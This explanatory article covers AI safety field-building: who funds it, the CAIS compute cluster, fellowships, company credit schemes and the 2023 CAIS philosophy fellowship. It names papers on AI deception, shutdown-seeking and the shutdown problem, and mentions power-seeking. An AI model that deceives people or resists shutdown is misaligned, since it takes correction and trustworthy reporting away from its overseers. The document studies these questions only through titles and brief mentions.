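# Field-building in AI safety: compute grants, fellowships and speaker programmes, and whether they change what gets researched

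## What field-building means and who pays for it

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers never intended. Field-building is work to grow or shape the community of people who do this research. Its tools include free computing power, paid fellowships, invited speakers, workshops, prizes, courses and student groups. Philanthropists have paid for most of this work since 2015, and their spending rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. The effect of that spending is much less clear. Some of the people a programme supports would have entered the field and studied the same questions without it.

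The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* entry defines the term as any effort at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. (The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied many of the field's early members.) Funders often say "capacity-building" instead. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, the largest of them, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), lists three kinds of project that qualify: those that bring new people into work on the risks, those that support people already there, and those that add to public discussion. "Object-level" work, such as technical research, does not qualify. So the programme is unlikely to fund a university lab's research in general, but it might fund a training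 course that the lab hosts. Coefficient Giving admits that the line is fuzzy. For example, a fellow who writes a paper during a fellowship is training and doing research at the same time.

### Three results that can come apart

Field-building can add researchers, improve the research, or change which questions get studied. A popular introductory course may double the number of applicants for safety jobs, who then all work on the same questions as the established groups. Free computing power may let ten existing researchers test their ideas on models of realistic size without adding anyone to the field or changing the questions they study. A good seminar might persuade a well-known professor to drop a project on image recognition and study deception in language models instead. She would add only one person to a headcount, but her students may follow her.

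A programme can shift research direction, meaning the choice of questions and methods, without changing anybody's mind. For example, a fellowship might have only mentors who work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It will attract and admit people who already wanted to do interpretability. This changes the field's mix of topics if those people would otherwise have left for unrelated jobs, but not if they would have done interpretability somewhere else.

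Nearly all these programmes rely on the same chain of events. A funder pays for places, computing time or a venue. The people who take these up learn skills and meet mentors, collaborators and employers, and some write papers. If enough of the papers are good, or enough of the authors reach influential jobs, other researchers change what they work on. The chain can break at any step, for example if fellows take jobs in other industries, contacts go unused or papers go unread.

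The evidence also gets thinner at each step from funding to changed research agendas. In 2015 a small project called AI Impacts won two grants, of $49,310 and $8,700. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that together they paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website, so the first step is clear. Counting the researcher's papers takes some effort but is feasible. Finding out whether those papers changed anyone else's agenda would mean waiting years and then making a judgement about cause.

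### What would have happened anyway

Ruth, an invented applicant, is in the third year of a doctorate in computer vision. She has read about AI safety since she was an undergraduate and belongs to a reading group. She applies for a three-month fellowship, gets in, works with a mentor on interpretability and publishes a paper. After her doctorate, she joins a safety non-profit. The fellowship's records list one new safety researcher and one paper.

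The counterfactual effect of the fellowship is the difference between that outcome and what would have happened without it. The records are consistent with three possibilities. Ruth might have entered a similar programme six months later and ended up at the same non-profit, in which case the fellowship brought her safety career forward by six months. She might have had an offer from a maker of medical scanners and taken it, in which case the effect is her whole career in safety. Or she might have gone into safety anyway but studied how models cope with corrupted images, the topic nearest her doctorate, in which case the fellowship changed a research direction without adding a researcher.

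If the fellowship had turned Ruth down, it would have admitted the next person on the list, so the effect of admitting Ruth differs from the effect of running the fellowship.

One might hope to learn what Ruth would have done by looking at students who did not take part. Suppose (the numbers are invented too) that two years later 80% of fellows work in AI safety, against 10% of other doctoral students in machine learning. The gap is 70 percentage points. But fellows applied because they already cared about the subject. If 60% of them would have gone into safety with no fellowship, the gap splits up like this:

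80 − 10 = (80 − 60) + (60 − 10)

The fellowship's effect on its fellows is 80 − 60, or 20 points. The other 50 points are a selection effect, meaning a difference between participants and others that existed before the programme began but could be mistaken for its result. Nobody observes the 60% figure, and much of the research on field-building is an attempt to estimate it. The conclusion about a programme can depend heavily on that estimate. If it were 75% instead of 60%, the effect in this example would fall to 5 points.

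### The forms, and the obstacle each one targets

Every form of field-building is based on a guess about what keeps people out or holds them back. The table lists the usual guesses. Its examples come mostly from Coefficient Giving's call and from *CAIS Field Building*, a catalogue of projects at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that lists "lowering barriers to entry" among its aims.

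| Form | Mainly for | Obstacle it should remove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grants | Researchers who already have a project | Large models cost too much to train or run | CAIS's free compute cluster |
| Fellowships | Students and early-career researchers, sometimes professionals from other disciplines | No mentor, no income while changing subject, few contacts | MATS, a mentored research programme in Berkeley |
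| Talks and workshops | Established academics and possible entrants | Little acquaintance with safety research or the people who do it | The 2023 New Orleans Alignment Workshop, which the non-profit FAR.AI hosted |
| Prizes | People with the right skills and other priorities | Little reward for work on an unfamiliar problem | SafeBench, $250,000 for new safety benchmarks |
| Courses | Newcomers, including people with full-time jobs | Little teaching of the subject in ordinary degrees | BlueDot Impact's online courses |
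| University groups | Undergraduates and graduate students | No peers who share the interest | Harvard's student AI safety group |

Courses and student groups may influence research direction more than compute grants do, because they reach people who are still choosing a question, while a grant reaches someone who has already picked one. But compute grants could also influence that choice, since a researcher may have picked a question because it needs only a small model, and cheaper compute would give them more options.

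Programmes also combine forms of support. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call for applicants to hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, offers grant money, office space and compute, and applicants may ask for any combination. This is convenient for applicants but makes it hard to tell later which kind of support mattered.

### From Puerto Rico to the FTX collapse

The first large effort began in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a young volunteer-run non-profit in Boston, brought AI researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of the technology. Elon Musk took part, and on 15 January CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, announced that he had given $10 million for a grants programme, most of it for technical research and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. By July FLI had chosen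 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Their proposed topics included how machines could learn human preferences by watching behaviour, how AI systems could explain their decisions, and how people could keep control of autonomous weapons. FLI held back the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas turned out most promising.

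Musk's money covered about $6 million of that first round. Open Philanthropy contributed the remaining $1,186,000, and its write-up of the grant is an early and unusually frank attempt to estimate what would have happened without it. Its staff thought the extra proposals were very unlikely to have won money from the competition otherwise, since Musk's contribution was limited to that amount, but fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. They made the grant anyway because they doubted that most of the projects had another funder available, and because they worried that rejection would put talented applicants off the subject for good. That worry concerns the growth of the field, and counting the papers from the 37 teams could not test it.

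In the same write-up, Open Philanthropy said it was too early to know which lines of research would matter, so it had hoped for breadth and was pleased with the variety it got. However, FLI had advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that long applications for small sums had deterred some strong proposals from leading institutions. It suggested this was part of the reason why deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, was under-represented among the winners. If that is right, the budget guidance affected which research the field's first grant round funded.

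Around 2018, field-builders began to focus on people at the start of their careers. Volunteers ran the first AI Safety Camp, where teams of newcomers worked on short research projects, and Open Philanthropy awarded the first of its fellowships for doctoral students in AI. A larger expansion came in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy put out a call for outreach projects in 2021, and Stanford students started MATS that winter. In 2022, CAIS ran a workshop and a competition at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

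The FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in late February 2022. By mid-2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Only 76 of them, worth about $20 million, fell under artificial intelligence. Another 61, worth $34 million, went to effective altruism, whose groups and events also steered people towards AI safety. The fund also gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to hand out largely at their own discretion.

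The Future Fund lasted under nine months. FTX ran out of money in November 2022, and the fund's whole team resigned on 10 November. They wrote in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). A shock like this could help show what would have happened without the grants, because a project that carried on unchanged after losing its grant had not needed it. But other donors may have stepped in, and the projects that died are the hardest to trace.

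Spending has since grown far beyond that level. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's spending on technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and forecasts over $1 billion for 2026. In August 2026 alone, the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

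### Who pays now

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Other donors are a growing source of funds, and Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million of their money in 2025, across all its causes. Its capacity-building team, the part of the organisation most relevant to field-building, reports giving more than $150 million in 2025. The team has 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmaking capacity, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, the careers service 80,000 Hours and many student groups. The money also reaches ordinary universities. In March 2026, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) invited the university's science faculty to apply to the capacity-building programme and put the average grant at around $300,000, with wide variation.

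The grants have also become larger and quicker. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant pays for research itself rather than field-building, but it is large enough that it will create many jobs in the field. A smaller grant of $10 million, which bears more directly on research direction, will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It was approved 12 days after the first conversation. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving has also been looking for people to found new safety organisations, and it pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

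In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, a Coefficient Giving staff member argued that the main shortage is now of people who can vet projects. The staff member wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. One reader objected that he could name five organisations, including MATS, that could each absorb an extra $10 million. The reply was that such groups might want other donors to stay independent, might fall below the funder's bar for additional money, or might still be waiting in the queue. Someone recruiting staff has reason to stress a shortage of them, but the queue does suggest that grantmakers' attention is scarce as well as money.

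The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is the most convenient source for the other private funders. The table below uses its figures, except in Coefficient Giving's row, which uses the organisation's own. All the figures are totals for AI safety, and field-building is only part of each.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
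| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, with money from Jaan Tallinn of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |

Several of the 2026 figures are rough. The Longview figure is double the rise in a running total on its website over the first half of the year. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, is harder to estimate. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but that category also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The share that reaches AI safety research, let alone field-building, could be much smaller than $250 million.

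Governments also fund field-building, often alongside companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the money available at £27 million. Partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million. The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. They span mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science, so the research grants are also an attempt to get people from other disciplines to work on alignment.

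Smaller funds look for gaps to fill. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that closed in October 2026, offered about $10 million for work on what countries other than the United States and China can do, and included a section on growing that field. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues for a new fund on the grounds that large grants to established organisations depend on the small early grants that got those organisations started.

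Having so many programmes matters in Ruth's case, because someone rejected by one fellowship is more likely to find a place in another. Each programme's own counterfactual effect then shrinks, even if the programmes together achieve as much as before.

More money may be coming, and much of it depends on the value of AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) tied the next wave of giving to two stock-market listings. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on 19 November, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. CAIS, which led a public statement against the company, added that Anthropic's leadership is "roughly" the sole funder of AI safety organisations. That is hard to reconcile with the funders'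 own figures, in which Moskovitz and Tuna's money dominates. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in the industry would cut several funders' budgets at once.

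## Free computing power for safety researchers

A shortage of computing power is the easiest to measure of the obstacles that field-builders try to remove. Most experiments on modern AI run on GPUs, the same kind of processor that companies use to train their models, and a large model can need dozens of them at once. A compute grant gives a researcher free use of GPUs, but it is hard to tell whether the grant changed the project or just covered computing that someone else would have paid for.

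### The gap between universities and companies

A typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs at a time, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud provider. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. The computing power used to build such models has been doubling roughly every five months, so four GPUs are a shrinking fraction of what a company uses.

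Access to GPUs is also very uneven. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 229 people who work on language processing reported how many GPUs they had access to. 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people had more than 100 each and together accounted for 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs in the survey. Colleagues who share a cluster may each have counted all of it, so the total is probably too high. Respondents at large companies had the most GPUs and students had the fewest.

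*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that around 30% of industry teams have better infrastructure than the best academic groups, while some have about the same as academics. It attributes the gap mainly to money, and also to the data centres and specialist staff that large technology firms already have.

Some universities have sizeable clusters. Stanford's AI institute shares 40 H100s, a fast Nvidia chip, among its affiliates, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. Johns Hopkins University has 128 H100s and 120 of the older A100s, according to *DSAI Cluster*, from Advanced Research Computing at Hopkins. American academics can also apply for time on national machines, but about 71% of the users between 2014 and 2023 came from the most research-intensive universities. Free compute from a charity therefore matters less to a professor at Johns Hopkins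 than to one at a small college.

There is less evidence on whether the shortage affects what people study. The survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked academics to rate their satisfaction with their GPU access on a five-point scale, where the middle answer was that they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted to. A researcher who has always had four GPUs may have learned to want experiments that fit on four, and would then report being satisfied. Questions like this probably miss much of the shortage's effect on what people study.

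Compute is not the main obstacle for some safety research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about experiments and interviews with human subjects. The main practical barriers were time, funding and access to participants. Free GPUs don't help a researcher recruit 500 volunteers, and they make technical alternatives, such as simulating the volunteers with a language model, cheaper by comparison.

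### How the CAIS cluster works

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set up its cluster for safety researchers outside industry. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines in Oracle's cloud, each with eight A100 GPUs, for a total of 256. Each A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which matters as much as its speed. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it will not fit on one A100 or a desktop graphics card, but it fits easily on a machine with eight A100s. Training the model takes several times more memory than running it. CAIS also keeps copies of popular open models on the cluster and runs a help desk, which saves small labs some engineering work.

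The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *New Project Approval Form* sets out the rules. The leader of a research group proposes a specific project, and CAIS staff decide whether to approve it. The leader can add four collaborators at first, and more with permission. An approved group has no limit on GPUs or hours, but its jobs join a queue. The scheduling software gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs and to groups that have recently used more than their share. It stops any job after 48 hours unless staff have agreed to a longer run. CAIS usually gives trainees and other early-career applicants only part of the cluster. For Ruth, the invented doctoral student, the best way to get access would have been to join a professor's project as one of the four collaborators.

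Projects must be about the safety of machine learning systems. CAIS refers applicants to its introductory course and to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, and it considers other topics if the applicant can justify them. It is "particularly excited" about transparency and about the adversarial robustness of language models, meaning their resistance to inputs designed to make them misbehave. It does not publish a scoring scheme.

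Group leaders lose access unless they report on their progress three times a year, just after the deadlines of the main machine-learning conferences. Access lasts for one or two four-month periods. When a group asks for more time, CAIS considers the strength of the proposal and what the group has produced on the cluster.

These rules give applicants a reason to change what they research. A group with several ideas will do better to propose one that is close to the topics CAIS favours and can yield a conference paper within eight months. Slow or speculative projects are poorly suited to this schedule. It is unknown how many groups have changed their plans as a result.

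Access has narrowed. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) once invited anyone to apply to use its compute cluster, though its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, warned that limited capacity meant the scheme was "primarily for professors". At one point CAIS closed the form. By September 2025, according to its programme page, the only new outside applicants it accepted were researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. These researchers have already committed to a safety project and found a funder for it. The cluster can let them run larger experiments, but it is unlikely to bring them into the field, unless the promise of free GPUs persuades some of them to apply to Schmidt Sciences.

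In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety still listed the cluster among its active projects, but did not give its size. The latest dated figure is 256 GPUs, from the programme page in September 2025, and the cluster may have shrunk since. The GPUs are A100s, a model released in 2020, so the same 256 chips are less useful to researchers than they were when the scheme began.

### What the cluster produced

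The Center for AI Safety reported in its year-in-review newsletter, *AISN #45* (2024), that the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers since it opened. Of those papers, 77 were from 2024. Together, the papers had more than 4,000 citations, an average of about 37 each, though a few famous ones probably account for much of the total.

A rough calculation shows how much computing each paper could have used:

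256 GPUs × 8,760 hours in a year = 2,242,560 GPU-hours

2,242,560 GPU-hours ÷ 77 papers ≈ 29,100 GPU-hours per paper

The true average was probably lower, because some GPUs sat idle and some projects never led to a paper. But some of the 2024 papers will have used computing time from 2023, which the calculation leaves out.

Rental prices for A100s vary by provider and contract length. Each dollar of the hourly rate adds about $29,000 to the computing cost of a paper and $2.24 million to the cost of running the cluster for a year. At an assumed $2 an hour, computing would have cost at most about $58,000 per paper and about $4.5 million for the whole year.

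Someone who kept four GPUs busy all year would use 35,000 GPU-hours, more than the average for a paper from the CAIS cluster. So the typical academic in the 2024 survey could, in principle, have supplied the same number of hours from equipment already at hand. In practice, those four GPUs may be slower and have too little memory for a large model. A cluster can also run one experiment on 64 or 128 GPUs at once in the week before a deadline. The cluster therefore probably helps researchers more by allowing bigger models and faster results than by adding GPU-hours. For comparison, a UK government call in June 2026 offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, according to Academic Jobs' *UK Government Launches AI Open Access Research Call Empowering University Researchers* (2026). That call was for AI in science, and its largest award would equal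 more than 60% of the CAIS cluster's annual GPU-hours.

### Who wrote the papers

CAIS's programme page lists 53 supported papers, just under half of the 109. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, is listed as an author on eight of them and as the only author on three. Other papers may also have CAIS staff among their authors, but the page does not give authors' employers. CAIS counts at least one paper, HarmBench (a set of tests for attacks on language models), both as work the cluster supported and, in the 2024 newsletter, as its own research.

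A few researchers also account for much of the list. Hendrycks, the Berkeley security researcher David Wagner (six papers), the interpretability researcher David Bau (five), and Owain Evans, Cihang Xie and Xiangyu Zhang (four each) together appear on 30 of the 53 papers. This could be because productive groups got extensions, which is how the rules were meant to work.

Hendrycks, Evans, David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jeffrey Ladish and Neel Nanda were all well known for work on risks from advanced AI before 2023, and at least one of them appears on 18 of the 53 papers, or about a third. A longer list of names or a broader definition of safety would raise the count of papers from people who already worked on safety. However, some of the 18 may also have been a student's first safety project.

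Many of the others come from computer security. Two of Wagner's papers are about detecting Android malware and finding flaws in source code, topics that security researchers studied long before CAIS existed. CAIS may have drawn such groups towards AI safety, or it may have supported qualifying work that they would have done anyway.

Three papers from the list show how differently the same grant can work:

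- **The "reversal curse".** Evans and six co-authors found that a language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that "B is A". Evans was already an established safety researcher, so the cluster did not recruit him. The experiments involved training existing models a little further, which costs far less than building one from scratch, so he could plausibly have found the computing elsewhere.
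- **Representation engineering.** Hendrycks and 20 co-authors looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then used these to change its behaviour. Since the director of CAIS is an author, this was partly CAIS supporting its own research. But if other groups took up the method because of the paper, the compute did influence research direction, only through readers instead of through the people who received it.
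- **VisualWebArena.** A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can complete tasks on websites where they have to understand images as well as text. The team was known for work on language and agents, not safety, so this is the best candidate of the three for having brought in outsiders. It is also the one with the weakest connection to safety. The list does not tell us whether the team went on to do safety research.

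Judging any of these cases would require knowing how many GPU-hours the project used, what other compute the researchers could have used, and what they worked on before and after. Data on rejected applicants would be especially informative. CAIS must already have some of this information, because group leaders report to it three times a year and the queue depends on a record of how much each group has used. If it published usage by project, readers could at least separate the papers that needed a large cluster from those that ran on a few GPUs for a weekend.

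### Compute as part of a larger grant

Most other schemes combine computing with something else. MATS gives its fellows a compute budget and a mentor. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project works on a larger scale, offering up to £1 million per project, with cloud computing as an optional extra. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian partner in the fund, put the pool of Amazon cloud credits at up to £5 million. Grantees can ask for a salary if they need that more than GPUs.

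Selection had two stages. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria for the first stage: whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute says it shortlisted 101 and gave each team an adviser from the field, who spent four weeks working with them on the research plan, the budget and the argument for why the project would reduce risk. A separate panel then chose the 60 winners.

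Those four weeks probably influence research direction more than anything in CAIS's rules, because an adviser can suggest a different question before the research starts. The UK AI Security Institute has a statement of each shortlisted project from before the advice and a full proposal from after it, and comparing the two would show how much the advisers changed applicants' plans. The comparison could not show whether the research would have happened without the grant, and none of the five criteria covers this. The institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, does ask for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", though applicants have every reason to claim that this is true of their projects.

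The winners from other disciplines include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Such theory may need hardly any computing. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI argued when it contributed to the fund that AI developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs very large-scale computing, while outsiders can explore ideas that do not fit a company's plans. If that is right, giving outsiders more GPUs may do less for the variety of research than paying salaries to people with unusual ideas. OpenAI has an interest in this division of labour, since it leaves the experiments on the most advanced models to companies like itself.

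When it announced the winners, the UK AI Security Institute said the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, it said on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, but that other academic grants would follow.

In 2023–24 OpenAI ran its own programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*. With Eric Schmidt, it announced $10 million for research on how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under control. Labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for a year, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The $75,000 for research costs would have paid for the average CAIS paper's 29,100 GPU-hours at any price up to about $2.58 an hour.

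OpenAI openly intended the programme to change what people researched. It said that applicants needed no experience in alignment and that it was looking for people new to the field. It also named the topics it wanted, including interpretability and "weak-to-strong generalization", the study of how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. Its promise to answer within four weeks of the deadline helped newcomers, who might otherwise have committed to another project while they waited. Finding out whether the programme worked would require checking what the new recruits were studying after the money ran out.

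### Credits and access from AI companies

In 2026 the companies' schemes mostly offer credits for their own services. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes one for safety and alignment researchers. Successful applicants normally get $1,000 in credits for querying Claude models. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and receives thousands a month, so it does not reply to those it turns down. A thousand dollars will pay for a pilot study but not a research programme, and a serious researcher could often find that much elsewhere. Each grant therefore probably has little effect on what gets researched, except when it goes to a student or independent researcher with no budget.

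The scheme's conditions also affect what people can study. The scheme does not include unreleased models. Participants have to follow the normal usage policy, so anyone who studies how to break a model's safeguards risks having their account restricted. Anthropic offers two ways round this, a bug bounty programme and an exemption that its employees can request, but only for close collaborators.

In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service, for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and provides a stipend, a mentor, computing power and credits. Fellows have no access to OpenAI's internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research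 fellowship* (2026), and OpenAI expects each of them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. For policy research, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the intelligence age* announced $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, after more than 400 people and organisations had applied.

The kind of access matters as well as the amount, because it limits the methods a researcher can use.

| Kind of access | Example | What researchers can do with it |
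|---|---|---|
| Time on GPUs | CAIS cluster | Train open models, alter them and study their internal computations |
| Credits for a training service | Thinking Machines Lab | Retrain open models without managing the hardware |
| Credits for queries | Anthropic | Test how a company's released models behave |
| On-site access | OpenAI's outside assessors | Evaluate models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company |

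Someone who wants to do mechanistic interpretability on a large model needs the first kind, because query credits only let a researcher see the model's inputs and outputs. If query credits are the easiest support to get, more people will test how models behave and fewer will look inside them, whatever the funders intend. On-site access is available to very few. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These are established groups with their own staff, so the arrangement gives them better evidence without adding anyone to the field.

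General schemes are growing too. *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (Campbell, 2026) reports that ChatGPT for Academic Researchers would start with 10,000 participants in the summer. The programme is not restricted to safety research, but it will also reduce the difference a safety-only grant makes.

### Does safety compute also speed up AI?

Some people object that free computing for safety research may make AI more capable, and so add to the risk it was supposed to reduce. Improvements in safety and capabilities are hard to separate. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a benchmark that reveals a weakness gives developers something to fix. Some of the evidence for this worry comes from CAIS itself. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by its researchers, argued that scores on most benchmarks, including many safety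 benchmarks, rise with a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it. It concluded that much supposed safety work does not measure or improve anything distinct from capabilities.

CAIS doesn't allow its cluster to be used for projects that improve general capabilities, or for "work that improves safety as a consequence of improving general capabilities". It uses "general capabilities" to mean things like accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and the ability to make a sequence of decisions in a typical environment. CAIS can suspend anyone who uses the cluster for something outside the approved research directions.

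CAIS's rule is stricter than the one many funders apply, but staff have to judge a project before they know its results. VisualWebArena is an awkward case, because completing a task on a website is a sequence of decisions in a fairly typical environment. The team arguably only measured this ability, but developers use benchmarks as targets, so the measurement may have helped them improve it later. The Alignment Project also has a borderline case, a Stanford project on making AI training more predictable. Part of the plan is to test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. CAIS's rule might well have excluded the project.

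A better defence is that the cluster is small. One respondent to the 2023 survey of language researchers had access to 3,000 GPUs, nearly 12 times as many as the whole CAIS cluster, so whatever the cluster adds to AI capabilities is likely to be tiny next to what companies do with their own machines. The cluster can still matter to safety research, which is a much smaller field. One drawback of the rule is that a group would have trouble getting approval to study whether better reasoning makes models more honest, even if the answer mattered a great deal for safety.

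## The 2023 philosophy fellowship and what came of it

In January 2023, a month before it opened its compute cluster, CAIS began paying a dozen academic philosophers to work on AI safety full-time. Researchers needed a project to use the cluster, whereas the fellowship recruited from a discipline where relatively few people studied AI safety, so it had a better chance than the cluster of changing what its participants worked on.

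### Why philosophers, and on what terms

Center for AI Safety's *About Us* calls the field's concepts "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined" and names Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as philosophers who had already helped to develop the field. Under the plan in Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, a philosopher finds an unclear concept in the safety literature, analyses it, and publishes the result so that researchers and decision-makers can set better priorities. "Power-seeking" is a good candidate because one researcher may use it to mean acquiring money and computing power, and another to mean keeping options open. An experiment that tests for the first could miss the second.

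*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and postdocs $60,000 each, plus student fees and a housing stipend, for January to August 2023. Some of the fellows were more senior, including an assistant professor and an associate professor. In replies to the announcement, an organiser explained that fellows could continue their existing research if it suited the programme but had to do unrelated work in their free time, so only some fellows had to change topic.

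Thirteen guests gave talks. Nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Hilary Greaves, Shelly Kagan and Lara Buchak. The other four were AI researchers: Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley and David Krueger of Cambridge.

Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness and prizes for competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Twelve stipends of $60,000 come to $720,000, about half of the grant. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates the award to February 2023, after the fellowship had begun and the conference had ended. CAIS may have had an informal promise of the money or been ready to go ahead without it.

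### The papers and where they appeared

CAIS's programme page lists 18 original papers by the fellows. The year-end review from the Center for AI Safety (2023) lists 21, along with three workshops at philosophy conferences, two books, several op-eds and a special issue of a journal. If the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, the 21 papers would have cost about $68,000 each.

The fellows posted drafts halfway through the fellowship. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* collects them on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, with a request for feedback. At least eight papers from the fellowship later appeared in journals. The table combines CAIS's news list with the bibliography of *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a critique discussed below.

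| Paper, as CAIS listed it in 2023 | Fellows among the authors | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems | Elliott Thornley | *Philosophical Studies*, under a new subtitle |
| Instrumental Convergence? | J. Dmitri Gallow | *Philosophical Studies*, as "Instrumental divergence" |
| Shutdown-Seeking AI | Simon Goldstein | *Philosophical Studies* |
| AI Deception | Simon Goldstein | *Patterns* |
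| Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe | Simon Goldstein, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini | *AI & Society* |
| AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants | Jacqueline Harding, William D'Alessandro, Nicholas Laskowski, Robert Long | *AI & Society* |
| Predicting and Preferring | Nathaniel Sharadin | *Inquiry* |
| Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing | Jacqueline Harding | *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* |

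The special issue appeared in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, and drew more than 30 submissions. Kirk-Giannini, a fellow, edited it with Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. The three *Philosophical Studies* papers in the table, and a fourth by Sharadin, almost certainly come from that issue, because they all fall within 200 pages of the same volume. Journal acceptance is usually a sign of quality from people with no stake in a programme. It is weaker evidence here because both editors had such a stake, though outside referees may well have made the real decisions.

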